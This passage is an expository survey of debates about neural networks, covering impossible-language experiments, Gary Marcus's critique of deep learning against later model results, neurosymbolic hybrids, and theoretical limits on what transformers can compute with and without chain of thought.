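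Later experiments with GPT-2 conflict even on whether real languages are easier to learn than altered versions of them. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried six changes on each of nine languages. The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When the sentences were fully reversed, the real language was easier in only two of the nine. Their models divided text into units differently from Kallini's and used some different training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could explain the results, but argue that a sound test should not depend on such details.

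*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, by Wang and Ma (2026), also gives mixed results. They altered English in two ways, either reversing sentences or putting "NOT" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of those with an odd number. On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final error was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for the "NOT" rule and 1.81 for reversal. On the much larger text collection that Kallini and colleagues had used, the "NOT" rule was no harder than English (2.73 against 2.81), but reversal was still harder (3.54). An older type of recurrent network showed little difference between the languages. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, which they say rules out firm statistical conclusions.

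Another question is whether real languages as a group are easier for models than impossible ones. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Yang and three co-authors, compared results across languages and found that models did not separate the two groups. Ziv and colleagues found the same. Their models had more trouble with ordinary Russian and Italian than with any altered version of the other seven languages.

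Model size also seems to matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models that have billions of weights. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on a matching version of English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal from a random point onward | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
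| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| One fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| A new random shuffle for each sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models come closer to what Chomsky described. But the larger models had already read trillions of words of ordinary text before they saw the altered sentences, so they may have learned to decode scrambled English rather than learned an impossible language from scratch. Size is also not the only cause of the smaller gaps. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a gap of 21.8% on the fixed shuffles, well below that of the Llama model with six times as many weights.

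The 2023 claim is false as a universal statement, because some networks learn some impossible languages less well than possible ones. But the preference for possible languages is weak, depends on the set-up and nearly disappears for several rules that linguists consider impossible for people. The critics were probably right that standard networks do not share the human limits on grammar, but they had little evidence for such an absolute claim. Lacking those limits would not mean that networks cannot learn human languages.

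### Piantadosi and his critics

In a 2023 paper, *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models had learned syntax from text with no innate grammar, something Chomsky's school had long treated as hopeless. He also argued that the models are serious theories of language, because they make precise predictions about real sentences. In his view, they undermine the idea that syntax is separate from meaning and from statistics. He accepted that they train on far more text than children hear, and pointed to work on smaller data sets as a way to close the gap.

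Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that this gap is what Chomsky wanted to explain. They also held that a scientific theory must offer an explanation people can understand, and that a network's predictions do not provide one. Test scores will not settle this last point, because the two sides disagree about what a theory is for.

Roni Katzir, who co-wrote the study on wh-movement, argued in another reply that language models are poor theories of human language, partly because they do not separate what is grammatical from what is likely. Lan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", after which "is" is likely but ungrammatical. People who make this mistake in a hurry can correct it when they have time. "John would like to eat a freshly made splat" is grammatical but very unlikely. A model that only ranks continuations by probability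 has no obvious way to distinguish grammaticality from likelihood, although it might represent grammaticality somewhere in its internal activity.

Piantadosi's case is strong against the claim that grammar cannot be learned from text at all, but much weaker as an account of how children learn it. The child-scale experiments do not establish Chomsky's alternative either, because a learner may need a bias towards structure that is innate but not specific to language. Lan and colleagues set that question aside, and a network's score is not enough to settle it. Comparing networks' mistakes with children's would be one useful kind of evidence. Yedetore's networks tended to follow the rule based on word order, whereas the children in the 1987 experiment made other errors but not the ones that rule predicts. A network that learned from as much speech as a child hears, and made the same mistakes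 as children along the way, would be a much better candidate for a theory of how they learn.

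## Did deep learning hit the wall that critics announced?

Deep learning did not hit the wall that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in March 2022. Networks with many layers have since made large gains in mathematics, programming and puzzles that require working out a new rule, although they still make mistakes that are hard to predict. Marcus maintains that he was right, saying he predicted only that scaling (adding parameters, data and computation) would not be enough without symbolic AI. He did argue this in his 2022 essay, but he also suggested that progress might already be slowing, and a much better model appeared within a year.

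### The forecast from 2012 to 2022

Marcus first made the argument in the *New Yorker* in November 2012. He wrote that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He said it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences, and would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to". He quoted the passage in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a 2018 essay in *Nautilus* magazine, and said he stood by it.

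The forecast rests on a theory about variables. Marcus argued in a 2001 book that human thought depends on operations over variables, such as the rule x = y + 2, which works for any value of y, including one that nobody has tried. In his view, ordinary networks have no variables, so they can only approximate a rule near their training examples. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, he allowed that a network could succeed by implementing symbols.

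Marcus's clearest evidence was a 1997 experiment, which he describes in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, with one unit for each binary digit. The training set contained only even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

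The network failed because of how gradient descent updates weights. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input the weight carries, and the input for the last digit was 0 in every training example. Training therefore never changed the weights on that input. It also made the last unit output 0 regardless of the other digits, so the network turned 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110).

The result depends on the design of the network. The training examples fit two rules equally well: copy every digit, or copy every digit except the last and write 0 there. A network that used one shared weight for all the digits would follow the first rule, because it would learn to copy the last digit by training on the others. Convolutional networks share weights across a picture, and Marcus accepted that they solve the equivalent problem for objects that change position. His claim that deep learning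 had no general solution was a conjecture. In his 2018 *Nautilus* essay, he agreed that nobody had formally proved any limits on deep learning and said he relied on strong suggestive evidence.

In the 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits and supported many of them with published failures. Researchers had found, for example, that adding a distracting sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75% to 36%.

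*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 2022) relied more on observed errors. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. Studies of models larger than GPT-3 had reported that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus concluded that deep learning was perhaps already approaching "a point of diminishing returns". His case for adding symbols still rested on the theory that rules over variables apply to new cases no matter how much those cases differ from earlier ones.

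### What later models did

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of whether networks can pick up an abstract rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2018 Marcus cited François Chollet, who devised the original test, as one of the researchers who saw similar limits. ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026.

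Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, rose almost as fast. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, so the scores come from slightly different tests, but the corrections cannot account for most of a rise that large.

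Evidence also comes from outside benchmarks. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked for several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes November 2025 as a turning point in programming, when Anthropic's new model Opus 4.5 worked together with the company's programming assistant, Claude Code. After almost four decades of programming, Fowler stopped writing code by hand.

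Marcus had anticipated part of this pattern. Reasoning models use test-time compute, meaning they do extra computation before they answer, usually by writing a chain of thought. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that their gains were mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of training data with verified answers. He expected the method to work less well on open-ended problems. The scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 do not refute that expectation, because both tests have answers that a program can check.

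In 2014 he also proposed a test that is much harder to prepare for, in which an AI system watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did, or why a line is funny. When Hoffmann interviewed him about it in *'Not on the Best Path'*, he thought the AI systems available then might sometimes be roughly right but were far less reliable than an ordinary viewer.

Some failures persisted in 2026. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, who tested vision-language-action models, robot-controlling relatives of language models, on the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of pieces one at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The best model succeeded in 34% of attempts with three blocks, and none completed the puzzle with four. A hybrid of a network and a symbolic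 planner succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks and 78% with four, although it had not practised with four. It also used far less energy. This is good evidence for hybrids in robot planning, but, as Marcus acknowledges, the researchers had built theirs for this kind of task. The study also shows little about the strongest language models, which it did not test.

Marcus added that Claude Code, though impressive, still made plenty of mistakes and could not be trusted. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, November 2026), he still described generative AI as poor at following instructions. He gave no measurements for either claim. In the same article he conceded one error, saying that the high valuations of AI companies had lasted much longer than he expected.

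### The ten limits of 2018

The table rates each limit in Marcus's 2018 paper using the evidence available in late 2026. A limit counts as "reduced" if networks have made clear progress but still show the weakness he described.

| Limit | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Reduced | Large models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, as Zhou and colleagues found with SCAN, but they train on far more text than a child hears |
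| Learns superficially and transfers poorly to new situations | Reduced | The best ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, but robot models that could solve a three-block puzzle failed with four |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Overcome in large models | They write sentences with nested clauses, and Fowler uses them to write whole programs, which consist of parts within parts |
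| Struggles with open-ended inference | Reduced | Claude Opus 4.6 solved Knuth's problem, but the film challenge asks for a different kind of inference |
| Is not transparent | Standing | Researchers still dispute which representations networks use, as Vegner and colleagues show |
| Is poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Overcome | Chatbots answer the everyday questions that Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad |
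| Cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Too vague | The word "inherently" leaves it unclear what result would count against the claim |
| Presumes a largely stable world | Too vague | Marcus named no level of success at predicting politics or economics that would refute it, and people predict both badly |
| Gives answers that often cannot be fully trusted | Standing | Marcus reports continuing mistakes by Claude Code, and mathematicians and others have caught research tools inventing facts |
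| Is difficult to engineer with | Reduced | Companies sell working programming assistants, but surround the model with a great deal of ordinary code |

Nine of the paper's ten headings describe deep learning "thus far", so later progress does not make them wrong about 2018. The paper's forecast is its conclusion that general intelligence would require different kinds of solutions, because deep learning had no general way to go beyond its training examples.

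In the 2018 paper, Marcus also assessed systems that learn from unlabeled video by predicting the next frame. He called this approach useful but said that it left "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables", and he saw no advance there towards open-ended inference. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next word. This approach was the most important thing he misjudged in 2018. He was right that such systems would still need a great deal of data and be hard to interpret, but they made far more progress on inference than he expected.

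### Causes and meaning

In 2018, the computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more precise argument about causation, distinguishing three levels of question. A question about association is how often people who take a medicine recover. A question about intervention is what would happen if we gave the medicine to everyone. A counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took the medicine would have recovered without it. Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association. According to *Deep learning – deeper flaws?* (2018), a blog post that summarises his paper, he thought reasoning with explicit causal models was an essential step towards human-level reasoning.

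Suppose that 80% of people who take a medicine recover, compared with 50% of those who do not. The medicine may work, or the people who take it may be healthier to begin with. Both explanations fit the figures, but they imply different recovery rates if everyone took the medicine. No learner, neural or symbolic, can choose between them from those two percentages alone.

Pearl's argument is sound for a learner that has only observational data. But a language model is also trained on reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. A programming assistant can also carry out interventions by changing a line of code, running the program and observing the result. These sources of evidence do not guarantee that a network will reason well about causes, but they mean that its failure does not follow from Pearl's argument.

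In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. Then one of the people, who has only some sticks, asks for help against an angry bear. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller expected it to give no useful advice.

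They gave GPT-2 the bear message and also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 did badly on both, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in its test right when given a few examples in its prompt. Current chatbots easily handle both original prompts.

GPT-3 learned from text alone, so its result refutes the prediction about arithmetic, but it does not settle the argument about meaning. If understanding "bear" by definition requires some contact with bears, good advice about bears cannot show that a model understands the word. Many later models also learn from images, so an argument about text alone does not apply directly to them.

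### Does the 2022 essay support Marcus's defence?

Marcus has reviewed his essay several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he went through its claims one by one and marked most of them "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence. The only changes he wanted were newer examples and a slightly softer title, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. Several of the claims he marked as true were not predictions, such as the remark that few fields have had more hype.

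Marcus claimed further vindication in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He said he had been right that pure scaling would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, and that developers would need new techniques. He also pointed out that AI systems still made reasoning errors and invented facts. But he conceded that his earlier essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

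By May 2026 Marcus was less guarded. He wrote on X that the essay's substance was "100% correct" (Marcus, 2026). He described it as an argument that scaling language models alone would not lead to AGI and that developers would need to add symbolic tools, not as a claim about AI's potential upper limits.

The text supports much of this reading. It says there are "serious holes in the scaling argument" and that scaling laws are only observations that might not last. It gives four reasons for combining neural networks with symbols, and says that neither networks nor symbols will be enough alone. Marcus also wrote that, for the first time in 40 years, he felt some optimism about AI, because researchers were becoming more open to hybrids. The essay did not predict that AI would stop improving.

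But Marcus's 2025 article leaves out the part of his original essay that aged worst. It quotes two paragraphs as central to the essay, one on what the scaling measures miss and one comparing scaling laws with Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips. The next paragraph in the original suggests that deep learning may already be running into limits, including on reasoning and common sense. Five months after the essay appeared, OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates, and Marcus later called the model a "huge advance". The passage isn't strictly false, because it says "may" and "perhaps", but it gave readers the wrong idea of what was about to happen.

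The essay also said that deep learning is at its best when "rough-ready results" are enough, and that it would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the results in research mathematics, where an approximate proof is worthless. The second is still open, since nobody has built an AI system that people can trust fully.

Some of the optimists Marcus criticised made predictions that fared no better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that no radiologist had lost their job to deep learning. Nando de Freitas, then at the AI company DeepMind, said in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and that the only remaining task was scaling.

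It is uncertain whether scaling alone would have been enough, because the companies added reasoning training and tools while continuing to build larger models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quotes two prominent deep learning researchers, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, who doubt that scaling is enough. They share Marcus's doubt about scaling, but that does not mean they agree with him that symbols are the missing part.

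### Is a model that uses tools a hybrid?

Marcus's strongest claim to vindication is that today's leading systems are neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with symbolic AI. The newsletter Gilbane Advisor (2025) quotes his view that OpenAI and xAI had "accidentally vindicated" the approach with o3 and Grok 4. He made the same argument in 2026 in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, where he called Claude Code the most important advance since the large language model and said it was "not pure deep learning".

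Marcus's evidence came from the code for Claude Code's harness, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. The harness is the ordinary program that connects the model to files, tools and the user. Marcus pointed to a file of 3,167 lines that matches patterns by explicit rules, which he described as classical symbolic AI. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) says the leak contained more than 500,000 lines. It cites an estimate from two universities that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model continues.

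Marcus's 2022 essay already defined "hybrid" broadly. It counted AlphaGo, which combined networks with a symbolic search through possible Go moves, and Google Search, which mixes networks with rules. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs programs is also a hybrid.

Multiplication shows how much symbolic computation can help a neural network. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model with two billion parameters that still often got multiplication wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. He claimed that no amount of data would give such models a true understanding of multiplication. A model that can run code does not need to learn to multiply. It can write 47323 × 19223 as a line of a program, and the computer will return 909,690,029 every time, as Marcus said a symbolic component would.

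The definition becomes too broad when he applies it to training. In 2025 he counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used rules to check some answers during training and rewarded the model for correct ones. But in 2018 he had treated DeepMind's Atari player as an example of deep learning's weaknesses, although an ordinary program also calculated its rewards, the game scores. If rules that calculate rewards make a system hybrid, the Atari player was hybrid too, and its failures were not failures of deep learning alone.

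The hybrids that companies built also differ from the ones Marcus proposed. He expected deep learning to handle perception and symbols to play a vital role in reasoning about abstract knowledge. In Claude Code, the network interprets the request, plans the work and writes the program. Infobae contrasts this with the expert systems of the 1980s, in which people wrote a specialist's knowledge into rules. The model now supplies the knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The 98.4% figure is not evidence that the harness supplies the knowledge, because it counts lines in the harness, and the leak did not include the model.

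Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, says that until 2025 developers wrote rules for each case and used the model only to draft text or extract information, because it strayed from the task when it ran for ten steps unsupervised. If a better model lets developers remove rules about the task, the improvement comes from the network, even if the product still contains a lot of ordinary code.

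Opponents of hybrids object mainly to building human knowledge into the system by hand. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". His view is compatible with giving a network a calculator or a programming language, since neither supplies a method for solving the problem. If "hybrid" means only a system with hand-built knowledge, the success of tool-using models does not prove Marcus right.

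Running old models in new harnesses and new models in old ones could help resolve the dispute by separating the effects of model and harness. Fowler credits both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, but Claude Code was already on sale when Opus 4.5 came out, so the harness alone had not been enough.

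## What can a transformer provably not compute, and how much does it matter?

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps probably cannot solve some problems that need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. This is not certain, because the argument relies on unproved conjectures as well as theorems. Critics who said neural networks were hitting a wall argued mainly from observed failures, whereas these limits follow from the transformer's design. The limits matter less in practice than one might expect, because current models write out intermediate steps, run programs and receive only inputs of limited length.

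### A fixed number of layers

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone gives us a list of swaps such as "first and third". A recurrent network can read the list in order and update its record of the cups after every swap, so it makes more updates for a longer list. A transformer processes the whole list in parallel. If it has 50 layers, it does 50 rounds of processing whether the list contains 20 swaps or 20,000.

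The transformer can save many rounds by working in parallel. It can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement while combining the third and fourth, the fifth and sixth, and so on. It can then combine the results in pairs, repeating until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 20,000 take 15. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the list, so with this method any fixed number of layers is too small for some lists. Complexity theorists widely believe that every other method has the same limit.

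### One symbol's influence

Hahn gave the first proofs of limits on what transformers can compute in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020). One of his examples was parity, a task in which changing any single symbol changes the right answer.

His strongest result covers hard attention, in which each attention operation takes information from exactly one position. For any such transformer and any long enough input, someone can set a tenth of the symbols so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a fixed number of the other symbols, however long the input is. Changing one of the ignored symbols changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must sometimes be wrong.

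Real transformers use soft attention, which blends information from every position. If attention is spread evenly over a string of bits, the result is the share of 1s. Flipping one bit changes that share by 0.1 in a string of 10 bits and by 0.001 in a string of 1,000. Concentrating attention on one position helps less as the input grows. If the weights allow one position to count 1,000 times as much as any other, it gets half of the attention among 1,001 positions but only 0.1% among a million.

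Hahn proved that this dilution persists through any fixed number of layers. With fixed weights, the effect of any one symbol on the output shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the input length, except for the last symbol, where the transformer gives its answer. An even string and an odd string that differ in one bit therefore get almost the same output when they are long, and the transformer's predictions become no more confident than guesses.

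This result for soft attention limits a transformer's confidence but doesn't rule out perfect accuracy. A transformer that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.001% is perfectly accurate, even though its confidence is barely above that of a guess. Hahn explained that he had not proved more because a proof that soft-attention transformers must make mistakes on logical formulas would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

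### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can compute parity accurately even when its confidence is low. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it gives the correct answer for strings of any length.

For example, when the input is 1011001, a start marker takes position 0 and the seven bits take positions 1 to 7. The first layer averages over all eight positions to get the fraction that hold a 1, which is 4/8. Each position then compares its index with the count of 1s, and only position 4 switches on a flag. In the second layer, one attention operation gives more weight to odd-numbered positions and another to even-numbered ones. Because the flag is at an even position, subtracting the even result from the odd one gives a negative number, which indicates that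 the number of 1s is even.

When the number of positions, n, is even, the size of that final number is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly each operation favours its positions. With c = 1 and eight positions, it is about 0.024, and the transformer gives "odd" a probability of 49.4%. With 1,000 positions, the probability is 49.99996%. The answer is still right, but the margin is almost zero, as Hahn's lemma requires. His theorem about hard attention does not apply here, because the first layer averages over every position.

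Chiang and Cholak raised the transformer's confidence with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers at each position to a common spread. In its original form, it gives the same output for 0.024 and −0.024 as for 0.0000015 and −0.0000015. Hahn's lemma assumes that every operation is smooth, but this one is not smooth near zero. Practical implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero. This makes the operation smooth, so the lemma applies and confidence still falls on long strings.

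The two results are therefore compatible, and Hahn's theorems do not show that parity is impossible for every transformer. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) describes another construction, with three layers.

### Threshold circuits and TC0

Theorists compare soft-attention transformers with circuits to find out what the transformers cannot compute at all. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its input bits are 1 or, in the opposite version, if at most k are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

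Nine gates can compute the parity of eight bits. Four of them check whether at least 1, 3, 5 or 7 bits are 1, and four check whether at most 1, 3, 5 or 7 are. If the number of 1s is even, exactly four of these eight gates output 1. If it is odd, both gates for that number output 1, so the total is five. The ninth gate outputs 1 if at least five of the others do. Longer strings need more gates, but the depth is always two.

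TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It contains parity, but theorists proved in the 1980s that the smaller class AC0, which allows only "and", "or" and "not" gates, does not. Both classes have a "uniform" version, which requires a single simple procedure that builds the circuit for every input length. Without this requirement, the choice of circuits could encode answers to problems that no algorithm can solve.

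In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Logarithmic precision means the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the input length. If values have 20 bits for an input of 1,000 words, they have 40 for a million. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so for long inputs the proof allows more precision than they have. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

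Intuitively, a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant. Adding parameters to those layers makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

### Which problems does the theorem exclude?

The theorem places transformers inside TC0 but does not establish which problems are outside it. To show that a problem is outside TC0, theorists usually rely on a conjecture that TC0 is smaller than some other class. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

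| Problem | Excluded if TC0 is smaller than | What the larger class allows |
|---|---|---|
| Track any series of swaps of five objects, or evaluate a nested logical formula | NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| Tell whether two-way links connect two points | L | Memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length |
| Tell whether a given context-free grammar generates a given sentence | P | Running time that grows as a fixed power of the input length |
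| Tell whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula | NP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in that time |

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, it is also smaller than the other three, so the conjectures become safer towards the bottom of the table. Nobody has proved even the last one for the version of TC0 that Merrill and Sabharwal used in 2022. They suggested that if a trained transformer generalised perfectly to much harder cases of a problem, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0 after all.

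They also pointed out that the result applies to exact answers on sufficiently large inputs and does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. Still, they speculated that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer would have similar limits, which suggested "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". A year later, they worked out what happens when the model does read its own output.

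### Written steps

When a transformer writes a chain of thought, it runs through all its layers again for each new word and can use the results of earlier passes, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the problem. To find the parity of 10110101, for example, the model can write a running tally that is 1 when the number of 1s so far is odd.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
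| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tally | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each step needs only the previous tally and the next bit, because the tally stays the same after a 0 and flips after a 1. The last entry is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can solve parity by generating intermediate bits in a similar way.

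How much power this adds depends on the number of steps. The table shows the results from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), with rough step counts for an input of 1,000 symbols.

| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 symbols | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most the problems in L, and no specific problem that such short chains are known to help with |
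| Linear | 1,000 | Can simulate any finite-state machine, which includes tracking the five cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Can tell whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| Any fixed power | 1,000 to that power | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, a slight change to layer normalisation, and perfect weights. Within those assumptions, the last line is a remarkable change, because P contains nearly everything that people regard as efficiently computable. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly concludes that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, even when its values have a fixed number of bits.

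*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes the usual method of proof, in which the written text serves as the memory of a simple computer and each pass through the transformer carries out one step of the computer's program. But the model must generate these steps one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical, and a quadratic chain for a 1,000-word problem would already be longer than most books.

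A transformer can also add dependent steps without writing words. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that such a transformer can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

### Blank tokens

Some researchers have added meaningless symbols such as "...", called pause or padding tokens, to a transformer's input. These give each layer more positions to work with, without adding steps. Suppose the task is to tell whether any three numbers in a list of ten sum to zero. There are 1,000 ways to pick three numbers in order, with repeats allowed, so a transformer could use 1,000 padding tokens to check all the combinations at the same time, one per token.

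*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of bits per value can compute only part of AC0, and that adding a polynomial number of pause tokens lets them compute all of it. With logarithmic precision, transformers with pause tokens can compute exactly the functions in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves the same TC0 result for a slightly idealised transformer.

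Padding therefore makes the computation wider but no deeper, and cannot take a transformer beyond TC0. A padded transformer can go beyond TC0 if it also uses loops, and the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. It can then evaluate logical formulas and tell whether a chain of links connects two points.

The 2025 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal also implies, without relying on any conjecture, that no transformer of the type they studied can compute the permanent for grids of every size, even with a polynomial number of blanks. The permanent is a number computed from a square grid of numbers by adding up certain products. The theorem uses a stricter version of uniform TC0, and Eric Allender proved in 1999 that this version does not contain the permanent.

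Experiments broadly agree with the theory. London and Kanade report that two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them. They also describe an earlier test in which a model performed worse when researchers replaced its chain of thought with dots, which, like pause tokens, allow extra computation but don't record intermediate results.

### Why training misses parity

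Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that let a transformer compute parity. They then trained transformers of the same size on the task, but none learned it under any of the many settings they tried. When they varied only the weight responsible for counting the 1s in their own solution, the error rose and fell so quickly that gradient descent would have had trouble returning to the original value.

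Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained this using average sensitivity in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for deciding whether most bits are 1, and 1 for reporting the first bit.

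They proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its answers on long inputs. These solutions are isolated points in weight space, surrounded by much less sensitive functions. Gradient descent is unlikely to find one, and a solution that fits short strings is unlikely to remain correct on longer ones.

This explains why transformers have difficulty learning parity but learn to report the first bit well. Earlier theories showing that transformers can compute parity don't account for the difficulty of learning it, and earlier bounds on the influence of a single symbol wrongly suggest that even reporting the first bit should be hard. Recurrent networks learn parity easily, so the difficulty comes from the transformer's design and not from the task alone.

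Hahn and Rofin add that the difficulty disappears when the transformer can write intermediate steps. In the running tally, for example, each new entry depends on only two bits, the last tally and the next bit of the string, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is.

### Longer problems than in training

A transformer may learn to write correct steps for short problems and still fail on longer ones. Handling inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, asked whether chain of thought keeps its advantages when the transformer must also generalise to longer inputs.

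Their answer was no under standard conditions: a fixed vocabulary, standard ways of marking positions, and an idealised learner that fits all its training data and prefers simple solutions. Such a learner is guaranteed to extend its chain of thought to longer instances of a problem only if that problem is in TC0. Chain of thought lets a transformer compute far more than TC0, but this learner cannot reliably learn to solve problems outside TC0 from short examples.

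The trouble comes from repeatedly copying arbitrary text and from looking things up by position. The running tally needs a lookup because the model must find the next unread bit at every step. Parity is in TC0, and Kraus and colleagues found a way to write its steps without any lookup. The model alternates "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 10110101, which has five 1s, it writes six words and the last is "odd". To stop at the right point, it only has to compare two counts, which transformers do well.

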